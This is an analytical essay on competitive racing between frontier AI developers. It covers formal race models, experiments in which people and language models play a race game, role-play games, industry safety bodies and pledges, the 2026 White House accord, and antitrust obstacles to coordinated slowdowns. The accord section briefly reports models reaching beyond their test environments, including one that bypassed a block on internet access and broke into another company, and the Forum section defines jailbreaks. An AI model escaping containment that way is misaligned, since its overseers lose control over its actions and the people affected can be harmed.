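A firm that runs at half speed for two years loses one year of full-speed progress. If both firms slow down, each gives up about 4% of its later profits to avoid two years of danger, which is worthwhile if the hazard is above 2% a year. If the leader slows down while its rival races, it gives up about 6%, so the hazard must be above 3%. Between 2% and 3%, a firm will slow down only if its rival does too, as in the assurance game. Stronger rivalry widens this range. With α at 0.10 and β at 0.06, joint growth is the same, but the range runs from 2% to 5%.

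When the annual risk of disaster is below 2%, both firms earn more by racing, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. At a risk of 1.9% a year, a decade of racing carries a 17% chance of disaster. Better information or more trust would not help, since neither firm wants to slow down. The problem is that the firms ignore the losses a disaster would cause others, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would slow down more readily if they counted some of those losses.

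Firms may also start out too far ahead of safety research. At a hazard of 4%, the formulas imply that two evenly matched firms would pause for up to about ten years while safety caught up. If catching up would take longer, they would keep racing, even though they would have paced themselves had they started from a safer point.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier, because the firms give up less growth. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.75 lowers the cutoffs to 1% and 1.5%. In Stafford and colleagues' model, by contrast, a modest safety improvement could make a race more dangerous.

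In the middle range, firms can sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other stops pacing. The threat requires them to notice when a rival stops, which may not happen right away because companies often use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed delay before a rival can see new capabilities, during which a cheating firm can build a lead.

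Under Fudenberg and Koh's formula, with α at 0.06, pacing can survive a delay of up to about 3.5 years if the hazard is 2.1%, and 22 years if it is 2.5%. With α at 0.10, the limits fall to about 1 year and 6 years. A delay of a few months would undermine pacing only if the hazard were barely high enough to justify it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the delay by placing outside evaluators inside companies, such as staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. That would help in these examples, but secrecy is a smaller obstacle to pacing than a hazard too low for the firms to care about.

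### How much of the race comes from the prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, numerically models a race between three laboratories. The race covers a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses a single share of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable, devotes 5% to safety, and uses the rest to serve customers. Safety knowledge accumulates over time, so a slower laboratory knows more about safety when it reaches each dangerous stage. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three.

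| | Share spent on capability | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing without the externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Racing without the contest for a prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule is the single share that would be best for the three laboratories jointly, and it comes close to a pause. The period still ends within six years because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so it grows roughly 2,900-fold over 69 months.

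To explain the gap, Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce the hazard to be worth accepting. Under the common rule, the required reduction is 0.25%, because profits that arrive a month later are worth that much less. A racing laboratory requires 8.3%. Of this, 0.25 points again come from the delay in profits, and 0.5 points come from the externality, since the laboratory ignores its rivals' losses. The other 7.5 points arise because a slower laboratory is less likely to win a commercial prize worth half the industry's value.

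The contest's share of the added *risk* is harder to state because it depends on which force is removed first. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the externality first cuts the risk to 33%, and the contest then accounts for only 39% of the gap. Neither order is the correct one, because the two forces strengthen each other. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%, but it falls to 44% if racing carries a 25% risk instead of 75%.

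These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability, a share Gan assumed. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no contest strength produces that share. Surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5% to 10%, though Gan argues that a full-speed takeoff should be riskier than these general estimates suggest.

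Open source would remove both forces in the model if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately. Nobody could get ahead, so there would be no contest. Each laboratory's research would also bring everyone's arrival forward and raise everyone's hazard in the same proportion, so each laboratory would weigh speed against danger as it would under the common rule. In practice, laboratories would publish late or keep some research private, and foreign rivals could use what they published. The model also counts only the danger that developers lose control of AI, so it omits harm that criminals might do with published methods.

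One laboratory achieves much less by holding back alone. If it adopts the 0.06% share, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%.

In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies accepted safety audits but no limit on speed. The accord would not slow the race in the model, because a month's head start would still improve a laboratory's chance of winning by as much as before. If audits led every laboratory to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, racing laboratories would raise the share they spend on capability to 75%. The risk would fall to 54%, compared with 4.1% if a common rule also limited speed.

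This result follows partly from the model's assumptions. The laboratories in Gan's model fix their speed in advance, so they can't delay a system that an audit shows to be dangerous. If audits could delay a release, an accord might slow development even without terms on speed.

### How many competitors there are

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spreading the same total resources over more firms increases the share that goes to speed and makes AGI more likely to be disastrous when it arrives. The risk also rises with more laboratories in Gan's model, from 53% with two to 75% with three, even though each laboratory keeps its own computing power as others join.

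Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that, with more than a certain number of firms, companies keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well try to win. This could be one reason some executives warn about AI while spending billions on it, and some companies ask for rules that bind the whole industry.

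Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk changes at the same number of firms. Extra resources can make AGI safer when there are few competitors, because firms spend part of them on safety, but make it more dangerous when there are many. A government that restricts computing power therefore needs to consider how many developers are competing. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a careful public project, or a company's credible commitment to go slowly, can lead rivals to slow down. Laboratories in Gan's model respond less reliably, since a small cut by one barely affects the others in the main example.

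Competition can also cause too much waiting. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to release a product now or test it privately first. A release reveals whether the product is safe, and because AI systems resemble each other, the rival also learns something about its own. A firm may rush to win customers, or hold back and let its rival take the risk. As the probability that the technology is unsafe rises, the typical mistake changes from rushing to waiting too long. At high risk, neither firm releases, which is the right choice. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product, so letting a rival go first is a much worse way to learn about safety if a failure would be catastrophic and irreversible.

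### Agreements that run out of time

Watching a rival helps only if there is time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause development when one is six months behind the other. Either could secretly resume. The less time the other would have to respond, the more the two must spend on monitoring to deter cheating. The agreement can last as long as each country gains at least as much from the pause as it must spend on monitoring.

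At the start of the pause, the country behind would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. This is longer than its six-month lag because about 81% of its progress had come from the leader's ideas, and fewer of those are left to use as the gap closes. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project could move faster each month. In the example, the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months in month 19, and monitoring then becomes too expensive. After two years, catching up would take 5.7 months.

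Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 32, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If both countries also commit to extra safety research and can verify it, the agreement lasts until month 25. All three periods are much shorter than the five-year pause in Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal for the United States and China. Gan had to assume how much each country values the pause and what monitoring costs, so the dates are only illustrative, but the cause of the deadline is clearer. Growing computing power shortens the time to respond, so countries could extend a pause by also limiting that growth.

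### Why transparency helps in some models and hurts in others

In the 2013 model, Armstrong and colleagues found that teams could be in more danger when they knew each other's capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh mostly find that transparency makes restraint easier. The results are compatible because rivals use the information differently in the two models.

Each team in the 2013 model learns how far ahead or behind it is, then makes a single choice about how careful to be. It can't offer to be careful if its rival is too, because neither team sees the other's choice until the race is over.

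In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms learn in time to respond whether a rival is holding back. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm gains less from speeding up if its rival soon notices and does the same. A firm that stops in *Racing to Ruin* loses less if its rival soon notices and stops too. The models also have no finish line at which one firm takes everything, so a response still matters after a rival has moved ahead.

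The same disclosure could therefore help early in a race and hurt near the end. If a small lead were about to give one side a decisive victory, its rival would have no time to respond, and the 2013 model would fit better. Emery-Xu and colleagues reached similar advice in a different way.

Restraint depends on rivals knowing whether a competitor has kept to an agreed pace, but the danger in the 2013 model comes from their knowing the exact gap between them. An inspector who confirmed the pace without publishing detailed test results could give rivals much of the information they need for restraint while revealing less about the gap. Rivals who already knew roughly where each company started could still estimate the gap.

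## Laboratory experiments and role-play games

The formal models make assumptions about how rivals behave, and only a few studies have tested those assumptions by having participants play out the race. Researchers in Britain began running role-play games about AI competition in 2017. A controlled experiment published in July 2026 used paid volunteers, and a study published a month later had language models play the same game.

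### People racing for money

Fernández Domingos and Han turned the evolutionary race game into an online experiment. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. The participants' average age was 28, and 44% of them were South African.

Each participant played the part of a company in a single race against an anonymous stranger. In every round, both chose to be safe or unsafe and then saw what the other had done. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. Players also earned a small income each round, in units worth two pence:

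| Player's choice | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each round after that. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players shared them. Only a winner could then suffer a "setback" and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe. If the maximum was 60%, a winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

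The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A race should last nine rounds on average, which gives these expected earnings for players who never change their choice:

| | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe, against a safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Safe, against an unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones. At 60% and 90%, the table describes an assurance game, since playing safe is the better reply to a safe rival. But players could change their choice between rounds, and one unsafe choice was enough to beat a rival who was always safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a single unsafe choice would carry only a 10% risk of a setback and raise expected earnings from 59 to about 99.

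Participants chose the unsafe option 64% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but the data did not support this. They added the 10% group later. It differed from the other two by only about a third of a standard deviation, and this may partly reflect who took part. The groups played on different dates, and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group. After adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences were no longer statistically significant.

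### Fear of falling behind or appetite for risk

People might choose unsafe development because they enjoy gambling or because they are afraid of losing. To separate these motives, Fernández Domingos and Han measured participants' appetite for risk before the race. Each participant picked one of six gambles, which ranged from a certain 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70. Those who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose unsafe development in the race.

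The rival's last move was a better predictor. Suppose a player who has just been safe has a 50% chance of choosing unsafe next. If the rival has just been unsafe, that chance rises to 65% by the main estimate. The analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which also allows for some pairs being generally more reckless than others, puts it at only 57%, and the effect narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

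The evidence on race position is weaker. After a round in which both players chose safe, being one step further behind would raise a 50% chance of choosing unsafe to about 57%. This result is barely significant, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first choice. After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimated effect is reversed, and players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose unsafe again. The paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, is therefore stronger than its evidence.

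People may also match a rival's unsafe choice for reasons other than fear. In repeated prisoner's dilemmas that involve no race, they often copy each other out of reciprocity or to punish the other player. A direct test of the effect of competition would compare people who have a rival with people who make the same choices alone, but everyone in this experiment had a rival. The older contest experiments that Fernández Domingos and Han review provide better evidence for this effect. In these, people often took more risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the reward. That agrees with the 2013 model with private information, in which the weakest teams cut safety most.

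### Where people departed from the theory

The evolutionary model did much worse at predicting how people would respond to danger. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, give its predictions under standard settings:

| Unsafe choices | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |

The model's sudden turn to safety at 90% depends partly on an unusual rule that only winners can suffer a setback. A player whose rival is always unsafe therefore does best to stay half a step behind and lose. That player can expect about 17 units by being safe once and unsafe afterwards, compared with 7 for being unsafe throughout. The loser of a real race to AGI would not be protected in this way if the winner's system caused a catastrophe.

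The comparison is also a somewhat unfair test of the model. The model describes a population whose members copy successful strategies, but each participant played only one race and never saw how other pairs had fared. Fernández Domingos and Han brought the model's predictions closer to the data by assuming that people respond very weakly to differences in earnings and often switch strategy at random, but they chose those settings after seeing the results.

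Still, frontier developers won't have completed AGI races to learn from either. In the evolutionary models, developers act safely without regulation once the risk is high enough. The experiment provides no evidence that people new to a race do the same, even when recklessness is very likely to cost them their winnings.

The experiment's low stakes limit what it can show about executives. Participants could earn a bonus of at most £5, and a setback hurt nobody else. An executive might be more careful with a company worth billions, or less careful because investors expect growth. Executives also have staff, regulators and reputations to consider, and they can talk to their rivals.

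### Language models in the same race

Fernández Domingos and Han also worked on the study by Pham and colleagues, which gave the two-player game to seven language models with the same payoffs and the same three levels of risk. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, they chose unsafe this often:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
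| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came closest to people on average, but its choices followed a different pattern. Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each player's next choice from five facts about the race. The rival's last move carried 48% of the weight in the program's predictions for people, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 was closest to people on this measure, at 51%, but it made unsafe choices far less often than they did. People were hard to predict. With safe and unsafe choices weighted equally, the program was right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

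Some models responded to risk much more than people did. Gemini 3 Flash was unsafe in every round when the maximum risk was 10%, but in only 54% of rounds when it was 90%. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in almost every round at 10% and almost none at 90%, and its average implies it was mostly safe at 60%. Opus 5's pattern is close to the best plan for the pair at each level of risk. That plan is easier to reach when both players are copies of the same model, so the result does not show that Opus 5 would cooperate with a different rival.

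Individual models also varied less than people. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while every race by Opus 5 fell into one of two. Researchers who used one model to represent a population of executives would therefore miss much of the variety in how people play.

Describing the company's executive in the prompt as very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The rates in the table come from prompts without such a description and may not hold for other wordings. This sensitivity to wording may be the study's most practical finding for companies that let AI agents make competitive decisions.

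A model can also make a valid choice without understanding the game. When Pham and colleagues tested an older, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a round had changed the race only 22% of the time. They did not give this test to the seven models in the table, so nobody knows how well those models understood their position.

Two of the models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, also played 180 races with three, four or five companies. Extra competitors usually add risk in the formal models, but here unsafe play did not rise steadily:

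| | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

This is a poor test of the theory, because adding players also changed the payoffs. The companies shared an income of 4 in each round, and being safe always cost 1. Two safe companies therefore earned 1 each, while five safe companies each lost 0.2.

The larger races also show why the effect of falling behind is hard to measure. With no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. With a risk-loving executive, it was unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suggest that the second pattern arises because unsafe companies move faster and so tend to lead. The human data have the same problem, because participants' positions were not randomly assigned.

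### The Intelligence Rising games

Unlike these experiments, the role-play game *Intelligence Rising* lets players negotiate and make agreements. Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and elsewhere developed the game, which Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk describes as a training workshop for present and future decision-makers.

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) described the first 30 or so events, which had between 3 and 70 participants. Early games had few rules. Players chose their own roles, and a facilitator decided the results of their actions. A later version had eight set roles: the American and Chinese presidents and their defence chiefs, and the chief executives and heads of AI research at Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, players negotiated, took public and secret actions, and assigned their AI researchers to projects.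 Dice determined whether the projects succeeded.

In almost all games, players kept putting all the resources they could spare into more advanced AI, even when its value was unclear or earlier advances had proved dangerous. Avin and colleagues also found that players often needed to cooperate on safety for everyone to reach a good outcome. Players reached agreements more easily when they began cooperating early or saw a common threat, such as a major accident or an unsafe system close to completion. This fits Askell and colleagues' view that larger shared losses make cooperation more likely. It also suggests that agreement may come only after something has gone badly wrong.

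*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* covers 43 later games, played between September 2020 and July 2024 and lasting almost 200 hours in total. A typical game had four teams, two representing states and two representing technology companies. The evidence consists of the three senior facilitators' reflections, which a specialist collected in a structured way.

Recollections of this kind can reveal patterns, but they are a poor way to count how many games ended in a race or in cooperation. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* reports that international agreements and challenges to their robustness were recurring themes. The facilitators concluded that races are destabilising and that avoiding catastrophe depends heavily on international cooperation. They also stressed cybersecurity and how unexpected crises can change the course of events.

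The races in these games are weak evidence about the real world, because the designers built a race into the rules. Teams compete to advance through a series of technologies, and one stated purpose of the games is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. The facilitators' views about AI also influence which actions succeed and which games they remember. Many players had some idea of what an American president wants but knew much less about the head of an AI laboratory. Players who release a dangerous system also face no consequences after the session.

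Role-play has some record of predicting real decisions. Avin and colleagues cite research in which people who acted out a conflict together predicted its outcome much better than experts who only imagined themselves in the other side's position. Researchers could check those predictions against what had happened, which is not yet possible for a race to AGI. The games are more useful for finding problems that a simple model leaves out, such as a company and its own government wanting different things. Facilitators could learn more about governments' choices by running the same scenario with and without inspections, for example, and comparing the outcomes.

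## Industry bodies and joint pledges, from the Partnership on AI to the 2026 White House accord

AI companies have set up two industry bodies since 2016, planned a third and signed at least four joint pledges on safety. The race models suggest that each needs shared rules, so that members agree on what counts as careful, and monitoring, so that each company can see whether its rivals comply. That may be enough if the race is an assurance game. If it is a prisoner's dilemma, a company must also lose more than it gains by breaking the rules.

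### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016, and Apple joined a few months later. The companies wanted to develop best practices, improve public understanding of AI and have a place to discuss its effects with outsiders. Charities and universities joined too, and outsiders held half the board seats.

The Partnership mostly produced guidance and information. It published a critical report on the software that American courts use to predict reoffending (2019), helped launch a public database of AI failures (2020), and issued guidelines on synthetic media and on releasing large models safely (both 2023). Following the guidance was voluntary. Nobody inspected members' laboratories, and a member that cut its safety work faced no penalty.

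Baidu became the first Chinese member of the Partnership on AI in October 2018 and let its membership lapse in 2020, reportedly because of the cost, though poor relations between the United States and China may also have contributed. Baidu could leave without losing anything important, which suggests that rivals could learn little about a company's intentions from its membership. The digital rights group Access Now resigned the same year, saying it had not found that the Partnership changed the attitudes of member companies.

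The database of failures is probably the most useful of these products in a race, because developers can learn from each other's accidents without revealing their plans. But it records harm after it has happened, and a company deciding whether to slow down needs to know what its rivals are doing now.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Only companies that develop frontier models can be members. The Forum publishes technical reports on safety practices and helped create an AI Safety Fund for outside research, which Longterm Wiki puts at more than $10 million. By comparison, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI alone was seeking at least $30 billion in new funding in September 2026.

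The Forum's main achievement is a private channel between competitors. In March 2025, 20 months after the launch, all its members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes:

- weaknesses in models, such as "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards
- threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models
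- dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or acting without human control

A year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks, and had used the channel to develop guidance on prompts that could have harmless or harmful uses. The Forum planned to try sharing information with frontier developers outside its membership. The update gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell whether members exchange warnings daily or a few times a year.

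Sharing is also voluntary, so a developer that had skipped a test could stay silent. In a May brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguishes sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies someone that something has gone wrong. The three categories don't include how fast a company is moving or how much testing it has done, which rivals would need to know to slow down together.

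Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies, all members of the Forum, were also using it to share information about Chinese competitors who copied their models. The copying is done by distillation, in which a developer prompts one model and uses its answers as training data for another, as the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) explained in Senate testimony. Anthropic had reported that three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

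This shows that fierce rivals can work together quickly, but the theory would predict cooperation here anyway, because each company gains by learning how to spot copying and none has to slow down. The companies also had interests beyond safety. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai noted that the announcement about copying also defended American controls on chip exports to China. Less copying might still make the race somewhat safer by extending the American leaders' lead over Chinese firms, since a longer lead leaves more room for caution in the 2013 model, but the American leaders would remain just as close to one another.

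### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting models from theft and reporting publicly on capabilities and safety. The government created no system to monitor compliance and no penalties.

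Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether the 16 companies had kept their commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched what the companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%.

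The results varied a great deal between promises:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Use a forum that passes on information about risks | 7 |
| Test for every kind of risk named in the pledge | 2 |
| Share information with government | 2 |
| Have a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
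| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Every company described what its models could do, which also helps advertise them. Companies did much worse on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average score for protecting weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A company with a low score may still have kept its word, because most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish evidence, and a company may have good reason to keep its security arrangements secret. Some of the promises were also very vague, and two researchers scoring separately disagreed on about a quarter of the items before discussing them. A company with a high score might have done the same work without the pledge. The lack of evidence is still a problem for rivals, because they can't rely on a company's caution if they can't see it.

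The six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored 74% on average, against 41% for the other ten companies. The Forum may have helped, and it has published reports meant partly to help members keep their commitments. But its members are large developers with the most models to document, so they might have outscored the others even without it. The scoring also favoured members slightly, because Wang and colleagues based one point, for a forum that shares information about risks, largely on Forum membership. That point is worth only about 3 percentage points, so it explains little of the gap.

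Wang and colleagues describe an earlier check that relied on the companies' own accounts. A year after the first pledges, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. The magazine found progress on testing, watermarking and safety research, but less on sharing information and letting outsiders report problems.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, came closer to limiting development. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which the risks from a model would become intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Besides American laboratories, the signatories included Zhipu AI from China and companies from South Korea, France and the United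 Arab Emirates.

Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to 20, and METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025. Publishing a framework is the easiest part of the promise to check, and eight signatories had not visibly done it. The promise to stop is harder to check, and it depends on thresholds that each company sets for itself and can later change. A cautious company therefore can't assume that its rivals would stop at the same point.

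### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

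Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control under the accord:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from hacking other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
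4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The provision on hacking came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which models reached beyond their test environments. This fits what Avin and colleagues saw in their role-play games, where players reached agreements more easily after a serious accident.

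The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that several of the practices were already in place, and that such controls don't always work. She gives the example of an OpenAI model that bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet, then broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

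The outside audit improves on the 2023 pledge because someone other than the developer would check the developer's safety controls. But the auditor reports to the developer's board, and none of the four layers requires a company to show the findings to its rivals, the government or the public. The audits therefore do little to reassure a competitor that is deciding whether to slow down. The signatories could fix this without revealing technical secrets by letting auditors publish a simple verdict on each company.

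The accord also sets no limit on how fast companies may develop AI, so Gan's model predicts that it would not slow the race.

The other voluntary arrangement of 2026 is harder for outsiders to judge. In June Trump ordered officials to develop a framework under which companies could let the government examine models for up to 30 days before release. Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only participating companies would see the details. She quotes a policy expert, Chris McGuire, who objected that "secret, voluntary rules" were no way to regulate such an important technology. Secrecy also makes it harder for companies outside the scheme to know what their rivals have agreed to.

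The government can impose serious consequences on AI companies when it wants to. That same month, it used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market until the company had strengthened their security. But the government was using state power directly rather than penalizing Anthropic for breaking a joint pledge.

The latest joint pledge, the ten Dumfries House Principles, is broader still and grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed it in early December. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* describes the principles as commitments to a "human-centred approach" to AI.

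### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and violations can bring criminal penalties and triple damages. If three laboratories agreed to delay their next models by six months, customers would have to wait for better products, and a court might see the agreement as a cartel even if the companies' motive was safety.

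The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and AI’s Threat to Humanity*, thinks a bare agreement to restrain innovation is unlikely to work. Courts have generally not supported such agreements, though he allows that a sufficiently powerful threat might change their view. He cites a 1969 case in which the government accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls. Those controls would have protected the public, so judges have some reason to be suspicious when competitors offer to innovate less.

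Hovenkamp's deeper objection is that competing companies would choose the most profitable pace, which would almost certainly be much too slow. This conflicts with the race models. The common rule in Gan's model is the pace a cartel would choose, yet it greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe. The model can't show whether that pace would be best for the public, because it leaves out both the public's benefits from faster AI and its losses in a catastrophe. Hovenkamp's worry seems right if the danger is small, but if it is anywhere near Gan's figures, an agreement that looks like a cartel could leave the public much better off.

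The Sherman Act applies to agreements, so a company may lawfully slow down on its own and hope that its rivals follow. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model could match each other's pace in this way. But without an agreement, companies would find it hard to arrange inspections and a common definition of "slow". Rivals may also lobby together for a law that limits all of them.

Hovenkamp prefers a standard-setting organisation, of which the United States has about 600. Courts judge a genuine one under the "rule of reason", which means a challenger must show that the organisation has market power and that its standard actually limits competition on price or quality. Members may agree not to deploy a product the organisation has identified as unsafe, and insurers may refuse to cover it. An AI standard of this kind could therefore delay a dangerous model, but it could not easily set a speed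 for the whole industry.

The process for setting safety standards has to be fair. One Supreme Court case involved makers of steel electrical conduit who got their people to vote against plastic conduit at a fire-safety association, regardless of its merits. The leading AI companies could similarly misuse a safety standard, for instance by writing tests that only a company with their resources could pass.

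Other proposals would change antitrust law. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, discuss a bill meant to stop the law from deterring legitimate cooperation on AI security. Senators also sought a narrow exemption for AI companies through the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a much broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration called the request "moat-digging", implying that the companies wanted to keep competitors out.

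Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, opposes exemptions for a different reason. She thinks existing law, the courts and the commission can deal with dangerous AI products. Hovenkamp replies that such enforcement comes only after the harm, and that if it were enough, society would hardly need so many safety standards for buildings and medical devices. His reply is especially strong when the harm is a catastrophe that would leave nobody able to sue.

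### Building trust or protecting members

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning the kind of organisation that Hovenkamp recommends. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (AFP, 2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis. The companies hope to launch the body by early 2027 and may call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. These functions would fill several gaps in the accord.

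The plan is modelled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them and is supervised by a government agency. But the AI companies have not set out any enforcement powers for their version, and it would operate without government oversight. It could end up closer to the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme than to the nuclear industry's inspection scheme.

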